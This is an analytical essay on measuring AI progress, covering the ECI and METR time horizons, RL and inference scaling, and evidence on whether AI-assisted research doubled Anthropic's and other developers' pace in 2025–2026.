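Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 fell from about 25% to about 15%. Greenblatt told a reader that the change came mostly from the whole year's evidence rather than from GPT-5 itself. Greenblatt judged that progress had continued but had not accelerated sharply. Greenblatt also expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years, which turned out to be a little too cautious, since METR's November 2026 estimate was about 110 days.

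### Are the points equal?

People who argue about the size of GPT-5's improvement assume that a point on the scale always represents the same amount of ability. Ho and colleagues estimated that the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier improvement more impressive. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made GPT-5 seem less impressive, or that there were too few data on the oldest models. Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues instead that the sizes of the gaps come from the assumptions built into the index, so there is no reason to expect them to match anybody's impressions.

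Lewis compares the problem to measuring temperature. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30, but no scale of AI ability has this property.

Equal gains in raw benchmark scores don't necessarily represent equal progress. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* notes that a designer can include many tasks of similar difficulty in a test, so a ten-point gain early on may reflect a very different amount of progress from a ten-point gain later.

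The ECI uses the logistic formula instead of raw scores, so the size of a gain in ability depends on that formula. On a given benchmark, a rise from 88% to 95% counts as about the same gain as a rise from 27% to 50%. Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler formula, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted their data about equally well. Under that formula, the first rise counts for less than a third as much as the second.

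Lewis doesn't think the choice of formula affects the overall results much. The more serious problem is the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. Without that assumption, the scores show which models are better, but not by how much.

People also design new benchmarks to separate the models they currently have. Many benchmarks released in 2024 focused on maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as models trained for those skills arrived. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, meaning that they separate models of similar ability more sharply. If the formula doesn't fully correct for this, the scale stretches at that point and steady progress looks like a speed-up.

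METR's time horizon could have a similar problem, since it combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. If success falls more sharply with difficulty among the longer tasks, progress would seem to speed up as models moved from the first set to the second. The same flaw could then explain why the ECI and METR's time horizon both show a speed-up in 2024. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a lower slope, showed no speed-up, which is consistent with this explanation.

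This explanation is plausible, but Lewis calls the evidence for it far from conclusive. The formula includes a slope for each benchmark to adjust for sharper tests, and it may be doing so correctly. Older benchmarks may also have shallow slopes because most of the models in the data score near the top of them. The 2024 speed-up in METR's results still appeared in Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, which doesn't rule out Lewis's explanation but makes it less likely that a quirk of METR's scale produced the whole effect.

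The objection is strongest against claims about the size of individual improvements. By the figures Lewis uses, the time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, it was 5 points, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A commenter on Lewis's essay replied that we should just take the logarithm of the time horizon, which produces straight lines. Lewis answered that a straight line is convenient for plotting but doesn't show whether ability grows with the time horizon or with its logarithm.

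The objection doesn't apply to rankings, because stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the models on it. GPT-5 is more capable than o1, and o1 is more capable than GPT-4, at least on the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks.

Statements about dates also hold however we stretch the scale, because they are based on days instead of points. The reasoning model o1-mini reached 136.6 points in September 2024, and no non-reasoning model passed that score until GPT-4.5 did in February 2025, five and a half months later. That delay could change with a different choice of benchmarks, and the two scores are close enough that their margins of error overlap.

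The claim that progress sped up in 2024 still has partial support. A smooth distortion of the scale could make steady progress look like a gentle curve, but a sudden jump or sharp bend requires either a real change in the models or an abrupt change in the scale at exactly that level. Lewis has identified a possible change of this kind in the scale but hasn't shown that it explains the bend. A real speed-up in technical work is therefore still the more likely explanation, especially since the bend coincided with a known change in how companies trained their models.

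The size of the speed-up depends on the scale used. Progress became nearly twice as fast in ECI points, but another equally reasonable scale would give a different ratio. The finding that progress was steady through 2025 also depends on the scale, because gaining the same number of points each year is steady progress only if every point represents the same amount of improvement.

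## What caused the speed-up, and can those causes last?

Training compute was growing quickly long before 2024, so its growth alone can't explain why progress became faster that year. Epoch AI points to several changes that happened around that time, within a few months of one another: companies used more RL, models wrote out their reasoning, and inference compute rose. Because these changes came so close together, we can't tell from the timing which mattered most. Each has a different limit, so how long the faster pace can last depends partly on how much each contributed.

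### RL started from almost nothing

OpenAI's o1 was far better than GPT-4o at maths and science, and Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes this to a new way of training with reinforcement learning (RL) rather than to much more training compute. RL was cheap at first. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million on it instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains.

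Few companies have published how much computation they use for RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), or 3.75% of the computation used to pretrain its base model. Epoch AI's earlier *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated the share at about 20% for R1, and under 1% for an Nvidia reasoning model that also learned from R1's answers.

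A small share can grow very fast, but only for a while. If RL starts at 1% of a fixed training budget, it can grow tenfold to 10% and tenfold again to 100%, and then it has taken everything. In practice a company would keep the pretraining and add the RL on top. If pretraining costs 100 units, the bill looks like this:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
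| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

The first two tenfold increases in RL compute together double total training compute. The third multiplies the total by 5.5, and after that RL compute can grow only about as fast as the company's whole training budget.

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with about ten times as much RL compute. Tenfold growth every four months would be 1,000-fold growth a year, while total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. In May 2025 Epoch AI expected RL compute to catch up with total training compute within about a year, and then to slow to the same fourfold rate. xAI may have reached that point almost immediately. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which RL used about as much compute as pretraining.

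Epoch AI also warned that companies could run short of suitable problems for RL before they ran short of chips. The problems must be difficult, varied and checkable, and somebody has to find or write them.

### What another tenfold increase buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how scores rise with RL compute. Their formula for the share of problems a model solves is:

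*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

*C* is the RL compute used so far, *R*₀ is the starting score, and *A* is the ceiling that the score approaches. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the score rises.

Suppose a hypothetical model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway between the two at 10,000 GPU-hours. With *B* equal to 1, it would score about 24% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million. The first two tenfold increases would each add about 16 points, and the last would add about three.

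The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, and the formula, fitted to the first half of the run, closely predicted the second half. But the ceiling depended on the model and how it was trained. Calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one version of the recipe. Longer answers also raised it, though the model learned more slowly at first. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute.

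So a company that hits a ceiling can change the training recipe, the model or the problems and start on a new curve. This makes the study's results more encouraging for RL than the shape of the curve suggests. But the study covered only maths and some code, and it tested models on held-out problems from the same collections as the training problems, so it doesn't show how much RL will improve a model's performance on week-long projects.

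Such curves also can't predict very far ahead. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped formula with a simpler one in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fit almost perfectly, although only the S-shaped one has a ceiling. Their predictions were highly reliable up to twice the compute in maths, but less so in coding and planning. A company deciding whether to pay for ten times as much compute needs predictions that reach much further.

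### Ord's case that RL scales badly

The best-known pessimistic argument is *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025 by Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford. It starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot scores on the AIME school maths contest, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

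Ord concluded that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL. This is roughly consistent with a later OpenAI chart, in which four tenfold increases in RL raised the score from 26% to 88%. The 10,000 figure is rough, since a straight line through the 33% and 66% points gives closer to 4,000.

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining. Ord then made the bolder estimate that matching one such step with RL would take about a million times as much RL. Ord thought companies had already increased RL by roughly that amount while no more than doubling their total training costs, but a second such increase would multiply the total by about a million.

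Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects mainly that Ord's data are too thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points. The best recipe in Khatri and colleagues' study also had more than twice the slope of DeepSeek's method, though at a much smaller scale. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases needed, which would cut Ord's 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold and make RL as cost-effective as inference. Early on, OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient because it was such a small part of total costs.

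Ord's accounting holds up much better than the exchange rate. The cheap tenfold increases were a one-off whatever the slope is, but how much worse the expensive ones are depends on methods that companies keep improving and don't publish.

### Did progress come from paying more per answer?

RL also taught models to use much longer reasoning. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* argues that this was RL's larger effect. In Ord's example, RL helped somewhat at a fixed answer length, but letting the model write about 30 times as much helped far more. RL might add 1% to the cost of training the base model, but each answer then costs 30 times as much.

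If progress came mostly from spending more per answer, AI work should have become more expensive relative to human work, and the trend should stall as the two prices meet. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord looked for this pattern in a METR chart of time horizon against spending. Ord divided the cost of reaching each time horizon by its length in hours of human work to get an hourly rate. The human engineers cost about $120 an hour.

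On that measure, o3 cost $40 an hour at the task length where its hourly cost was lowest, and $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Grok 4's hourly cost rose from $0.40 to $13, and GPT-5's rose from $13 on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence, and noted that the chart covered few models and seemed to overstate OpenAI's prices.

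In METR's data on individual runs, however, recent models' successful runs on tasks close to their 50% horizon had a median cost of roughly 3% of the human cost. That share didn't rise from one leading model to the next. Limiting spending also barely changes the trend. The length of the longest task that models could complete at least half the time for under 1/32 of the human cost still doubled about every three months.

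The two results differ mainly because of how Ord calculated the rate. A model's 50% horizon depends partly on its successes on tasks much longer than the horizon, so the budget has to cover those tasks too. Ord's method in effect assigns a two-hour task the cost of a four-hour one. GPT-5 needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, yet its successful runs on tasks of that length cost a median of $1.29.

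The run-by-run figures have their own bias, because models may succeed mostly on cheap tasks. Counting failed runs noticeably raises the cost of o1 and o3, but it doesn't produce an upward trend. The figures also rely on estimated token prices. They are still the better evidence, because they directly estimate the cost of the tasks in question.

An eight-hour job takes a model more tokens than a one-hour job, just as it takes a person more hours, so it costs more in total without costing more per unit of work. The move to reasoning models in late 2024 probably did include a jump in spending per unit of work, but the growth in time horizons during 2025 mostly didn't depend on another such jump.

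The price of a given level of ability is also falling quickly. o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million to get the same score in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the price of that score fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that prices overall fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks, so the savings on real work may be smaller.

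### What models can do without writing anything down

Another way to separate a model's ability from the number of tokens it uses is to make it answer maths problems immediately, with no written reasoning. It then can't make up for a weak grasp of a problem by writing more. Researchers can still compute a time horizon from the results, using the same kind of curve as METR.

On a set of easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes without written reasoning. The best such horizon had been doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. METR's horizons for agents, which can reason and use tools, grew about 7-fold a year for models since 2023 and 17-fold for models since 2024.

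The task lengths aren't comparable, because the tasks differ and Opus 4.5 estimated how long a person would need, so the growth rates are more informative. Models got better at reasoning without writing out steps, but more slowly than even METR's old seven-month doubling trend. Most of the extra pace since 2024 therefore seems to have come from models making better use of many written steps, which RL trains them to do.

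The nine-month figure can't simply be subtracted from METR's, though, because small gains per step add up over a long task. A modest gain in immediate answers could therefore produce a large gain in METR's horizons. Epoch AI doesn't think RL caused the gains in immediate answers. It suggests that these gains may require larger models, in which case they would come from pretraining.

### Bigger and better pretraining

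Pretraining is a poor explanation for the original speed-up. Ord says the growth of pretraining had stalled by late 2024, just as progress was speeding up. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's large non-reasoning model, scored barely higher on the ECI than the older and much smaller o1-mini.

But non-reasoning models also began to improve faster on the ECI in 2024, which RL on reasoning can't fully explain. Better training data and pretraining methods are the obvious candidates, though companies publish too little to confirm either.

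Pretraining matters more for future progress. If larger models have higher performance ceilings under RL, as Khatri and colleagues found, then pretraining and RL each make the other more valuable. Epoch AI put the largest training runs above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in May 2025, about 30 times the figure for DeepSeek's base model. One outside guess for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is 10²⁷, based on Anthropic's total supply of computing power. That is roughly what the existing trend would predict for a leading model at that date. Anthropic credited the model's gains to human research and gave no details, so outsiders can't tell how much came from size.

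Anthropic and OpenAI were still paying for further growth in compute in late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums also cover experiments and serving customers, so they don't show how much went into training.

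Fourfold annual growth can't continue for long from that level, since two more years of it would take Anthropic from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion. Scaling up also takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that a company can rent thousands of chips within days but needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands. Companies therefore have to wait longer to find out whether a larger step worked.

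### Training for what the tests measure

Another possible explanation is that developers got better at preparing models for benchmarks. Training on the test questions would make the scores meaningless, but Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* says developers commonly pay thousands to millions of dollars for new training data that looks practically identical to those questions. On this view, companies pick an area, pay to improve in it and then move on to the next, and AI isn't accelerating in the areas that benchmarks measure.

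If that is right, the speed-up should be strongest in the areas companies targeted and weak elsewhere. The evidence largely fits, since Epoch AI found a speed-up in maths and programming but none on the WeirdML benchmark.

RL would produce almost the same pattern, since it works best where a program can check the answer. Chess helps distinguish the two explanations. A program can easily check who won a game, yet Gemini 3 Pro had a rating of only about 1,033 on one leaderboard of language models, well below an ordinary club player's 1,500. Evidently, even when a task is easy to check, models become good at it only if someone decides to train them for it.

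The gains are still real. Models did well on olympiad problems written after their training, and Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about seven hours even when METR counted only its private tasks. Neither result could come from memorised answers. Buying practice material for programming makes a model better at programming, which is also what customers want. But benchmark scores then partly reflect where companies chose to spend, and how fast the scores rise is a bad guide to progress in areas companies haven't reached yet.

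### Has the predicted slowdown arrived?

In February 2026, soon after METR published its revised horizons, one forecaster argued that horizons had been doubling about every 3.5 months because RL was growing from a small base. The forecaster expected growth to slow during 2026, once RL took up a sizeable part of compute spending, and to return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. The forecaster also said progress might speed up instead, for example if AI systems became useful enough in building their successors.

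Even a temporary speed-up would leave models ahead of the old trend after the pace fell back. Over two years, horizons that double every 3.5 months would double 6.9 times, compared with 3.4 times at the old rate. They would end up about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, a level the old trend would have taken roughly two more years to reach.

Progress from RL itself should slow drastically. If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about the same amount of progress, then 1,000-fold growth a year adds three times that amount and fourfold growth adds 0.6 times. RL compute would then contribute a fifth as much each year as it did before.

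The 2026 measurements don't show a slowdown. In November, METR still estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and in September the best ECI scores were still rising by 14 points a year. But both figures are averages over a long period, so a slowdown in the last few months would hardly change them.

Results for individual models don't settle this. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. By the time Mythos Preview was announced two months later, that would have grown to 14.6 hours with a seven-month doubling time, or 17.6 hours with a 3.6-month one. METR estimated "at least 16" hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, which favours the faster rate but is far too imprecise to be strong evidence.

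The 80% horizons are the best evidence for the forecast. They rose from about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, doubling every five months, which is noticeably slower than the 50% horizons. But the 15- and 70-minute figures come from different versions of METR's method, and the doubling time drops below four months without Opus 4.6's few odd failures on very easy tasks.

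So the forecast looks wrong about 2026, and its claim about 2027 is still open. The accounting behind it was sound, which suggests that RL compute was never the only source of progress. Companies may have had more room to expand RL than outsiders thought, gotten more from each unit of RL compute, or made up the difference with larger models. All three explanations are plausible, and the published data aren't enough to determine which of them are right.

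## Has progress sped up again since late 2025?

The averages that show no slowdown in 2026 could also hide a recent speed-up, and public scores leave out models that companies have built but not released. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on both its public and unreleased models. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR didn't try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic didn't pay METR but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

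### Two years of progress in one

The public part of METR's case relies on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR compared the rise in Anthropic's scores since October 2025 with the rise between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
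| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one, at 1.9 times the old pace. But the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give a pace from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. So the scores alone can't rule out a very small speed-up.

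METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes its newest models harder to tell apart.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They based this partly on evidence the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers move faster.

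The assessment had other limits. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Still, Anthropic had a reason to prefer a lower figure. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company would reach if AI plausibly doubled the pace of improvement. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. It therefore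 seems unlikely that METR's estimate just repeats an exaggerated claim by Anthropic.

The evidence on how much of the speed-up came from AI is much weaker. METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up as of October 2026. At that share, if the overall pace had doubled, AI help alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so outsiders have very little to judge it by.

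### Was it just Mythos?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its AECI score was far above those of earlier Claude models. One unusually large model could have caused a single jump, and progress might then have returned to its old pace.

That spring Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up, or an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost users about five times as much as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. Todd doubted that AI help was the cause, because the models available while Anthropic was building Mythos hadn't made its researchers productive enough. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also lists extra compute as a possible cause, citing leaked information that Mythos belonged to a new tier above Opus. If extra compute was the cause, later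 models might improve more slowly as compute returned to its trend.

Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases also beat the trend. In the six months after Mythos Preview, the old AECI pace of about 15 points a year would have added 7.5 points, while the new pace of about 29 would have added 14.5. That seven-point gap is large enough to notice, but only when averaging over several models.

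Those extra data points came from unreleased models that METR had access to. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace of progress hadn't changed. The unreleased models kept improving too quickly to fit that explanation, and adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A jump and a steeper slope could both be real. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of brief posts, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways. When the graph included a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times the earlier slope. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from Mythos gave a ratio of 1.69. dprkay's best guess was that Anthropic had progressed at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and had recently reached about twice the old pace.

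The replots also show how little data there is. When dprkay left out Mythos models, the remaining, smaller models improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points for the Mythos line. Those trends can't both last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. The smaller models may have been catching up by learning from Mythos's output. Two unreleased models shared dates with public models, and dprkay took each pair to be versions of the same pretrained model. The scores within each pair differed by about 1.6 points, which is only three weeks of progress at the new pace, but the error margins on all the scores are much larger than that.

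METR's finding on compute doesn't completely rule out a one-off jump, because training compute can grow at its usual average rate even if one model gets an unusually large share of it. But a jump alone can't easily explain why the unreleased models kept improving so fast. A jump combined with moderately faster progress fits the published evidence better than a doubling of the pace from October 2025 onward.

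### Was Anthropic catching up?

The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may have had the same speed-up that OpenAI had in 2024 when it introduced reasoning models, only later. On this account, the 2024 bend in the industry's best scores came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's scores showed no similar bend until late 2025. The industry as a whole would then not have doubled its pace twice, even though each company roughly doubled its own pace once.

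But Anthropic had started benefiting from reasoning before then. In February 2025 it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length. The table uses AECI scores from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Developer | First model | Later model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, May 2024: 127 | o3, April 2025: 149 | 22 points in 11 months |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024: 130 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025: 140 | 10 points in 8 months |

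Anthropic gained about 15 points a year over this period, compared with OpenAI's 24. So Anthropic had begun to use the new methods but probably hadn't yet gained as much from them, which means its speed-up could have come later. A slow stretch before late 2025 would also exaggerate the speed-up in METR's comparison by making the baseline too low.

Todd's figures also support this explanation, since by them Mythos was a big step for Anthropic but a fairly ordinary one for the industry. Mythos was well ahead of the trend on Anthropic's index, but outside analysts converted its score to roughly 161 on Epoch AI's scale, close to the trend for the whole industry. (Todd thought 161 was probably slightly too high.) Todd suspected that the results differed because Anthropic's index gave more weight to coding and work by agents, while Epoch AI's depended more on maths. But a commenter pointed out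 that both results came from the same Anthropic data, not from separate tests that favoured different skills. The conversion only made it possible to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google.

The choice of benchmarks could still have made the speed-up look larger, because Anthropic's models improved most on the tasks its index probably tests most. But nostalgebraist notes that the late-2025 speed-up in Anthropic's scores also appears in the ordinary ECI, so an emphasis on coding tasks in Anthropic's index can't be the whole explanation.

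Catching up can explain why Anthropic sped up, but not why it would keep that pace after taking the lead. Looking at the best models from every company would test this explanation.

### What the rest of the frontier shows

In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record ECI score of 174. The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record.

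GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, which was on the trend line. The line rises 14 points a year, so it would have reached about 168 by the time Fable 5.2 came out. Fable 5.2 scored about six points above that, equal to about five months of progress at the trend rate. Gemini 3 Pro held the record in November 2025, with 153 or 154 depending on the version of the index. The record therefore rose by 20 or 21 points in a year, about one and a half times the trend, which is close to METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers.

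A single record score is more likely to be lucky than unlucky, and the margins of error are several points wide. But two companies reached the same level within weeks of each other, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. OpenAI had already sped up by adopting reasoning models, so catching up on them wouldn't explain its score either. This is the best public evidence that the whole frontier may have moved faster, though it depends on results from a few weeks in November.

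Google DeepMind, however, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

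Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview that The News International published on 29 November. The two accounts could both be true, because AI help could contribute a lot to each new model without raising the overall pace if improvements were also getting harder to find. Unlike the October report, though, Kavukcuoglu's remark did not include a measurement.

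OpenAI tracks similar figures. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), from September, describes researchers using agents to write code faster and run more experiments, but warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with those measures because research has many bottlenecks. In November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) added OpenAI's own version of the ECI as a measure of output. Such an index is more useful than counts of code or experiments for judging the pace of progress, because ten times as many experiments may not produce a better model.

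### Why one measure bent and the others didn't

On 22 November OpenAI published data that seemed to show a far larger speed-up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for tracking pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before any RL. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 40% gives a loss of 0.92, and 50% gives 0.69. The average loss over a large text is the log-perplexity, and lower is better.

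OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis of 24 November, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. Other fitting methods give a ratio of about 4 to 10.

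No comparable bend appeared in the ECI or in METR's own capability index, which METR introduced in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Some earlier OpenAI models help explain why:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 predicted text much better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that loss doesn't depend on RL, so it doesn't measure what models learn in that stage.

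In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation for the bend in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes it as a hypothesis that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its full research reports. The hypothesis is that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, such as by reasoning at length. Both abilities affect benchmark scores, because the tests let models write as much as they need, but only text prediction affects loss.

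As an invented example, say the index rises by 14 points a year throughout. In the first period, better prediction might add 2 of those points and better use of long reasoning 12. In the second, better prediction might add 10 and long reasoning 4. Loss would then fall much faster in the second period, while the index kept rising at the same rate. This pattern would also explain why the slowdown expected from RL didn't show up in 2026. Pretraining may have started to contribute more just as the easy gains from RL were running out.

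The bend may also reflect OpenAI's earlier difficulties more than a new general pace. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model behind the first big drop as two years of research coming together at once. On this view, loss fell so quickly because OpenAI released a backlog of improvements and then used computing power it hadn't been able to use well before.

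Anthropic's data fit this fairly well. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different text, so their loss levels aren't comparable.

The measurement is also open to doubt. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The tokeniser change can't explain a bend in 2026, since it came two years earlier, but it could have hidden some earlier progress. The loss data are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply in 2026, but poor evidence that AI caused the improvement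 or that it will continue at the same rate.

### Could better models keep making research faster?

If AI did help Anthropic speed up, the effect might compound. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this feedback loop into three stages: a more capable model adds research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort makes the next model more capable.

The loop can work without each round being faster than the last. Suppose one round of improvements makes research 20% faster. If the next improvement of the same size needs 10% more work, it takes less time than the last one, and progress speeds up. If it needs 30% more work, it takes longer, even though the researchers are working faster.

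Doubling overall progress would require far more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, so the growth rates of the two add. If each contributed one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two to four without faster compute growth would take three units from methods, which would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the Anthropic assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

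Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, which makes the speed of research proportional to √(labour × compute). With compute unchanged, tripling that speed takes nine times as much labour. The same assumptions turn other estimates of researchers' speed-up into rough estimates of overall progress:

| Source of the estimate | Researchers' speed-up | Improvement in methods | Overall progress |
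|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| Anthropic staff survey on Mythos | 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Needed to double progress | 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

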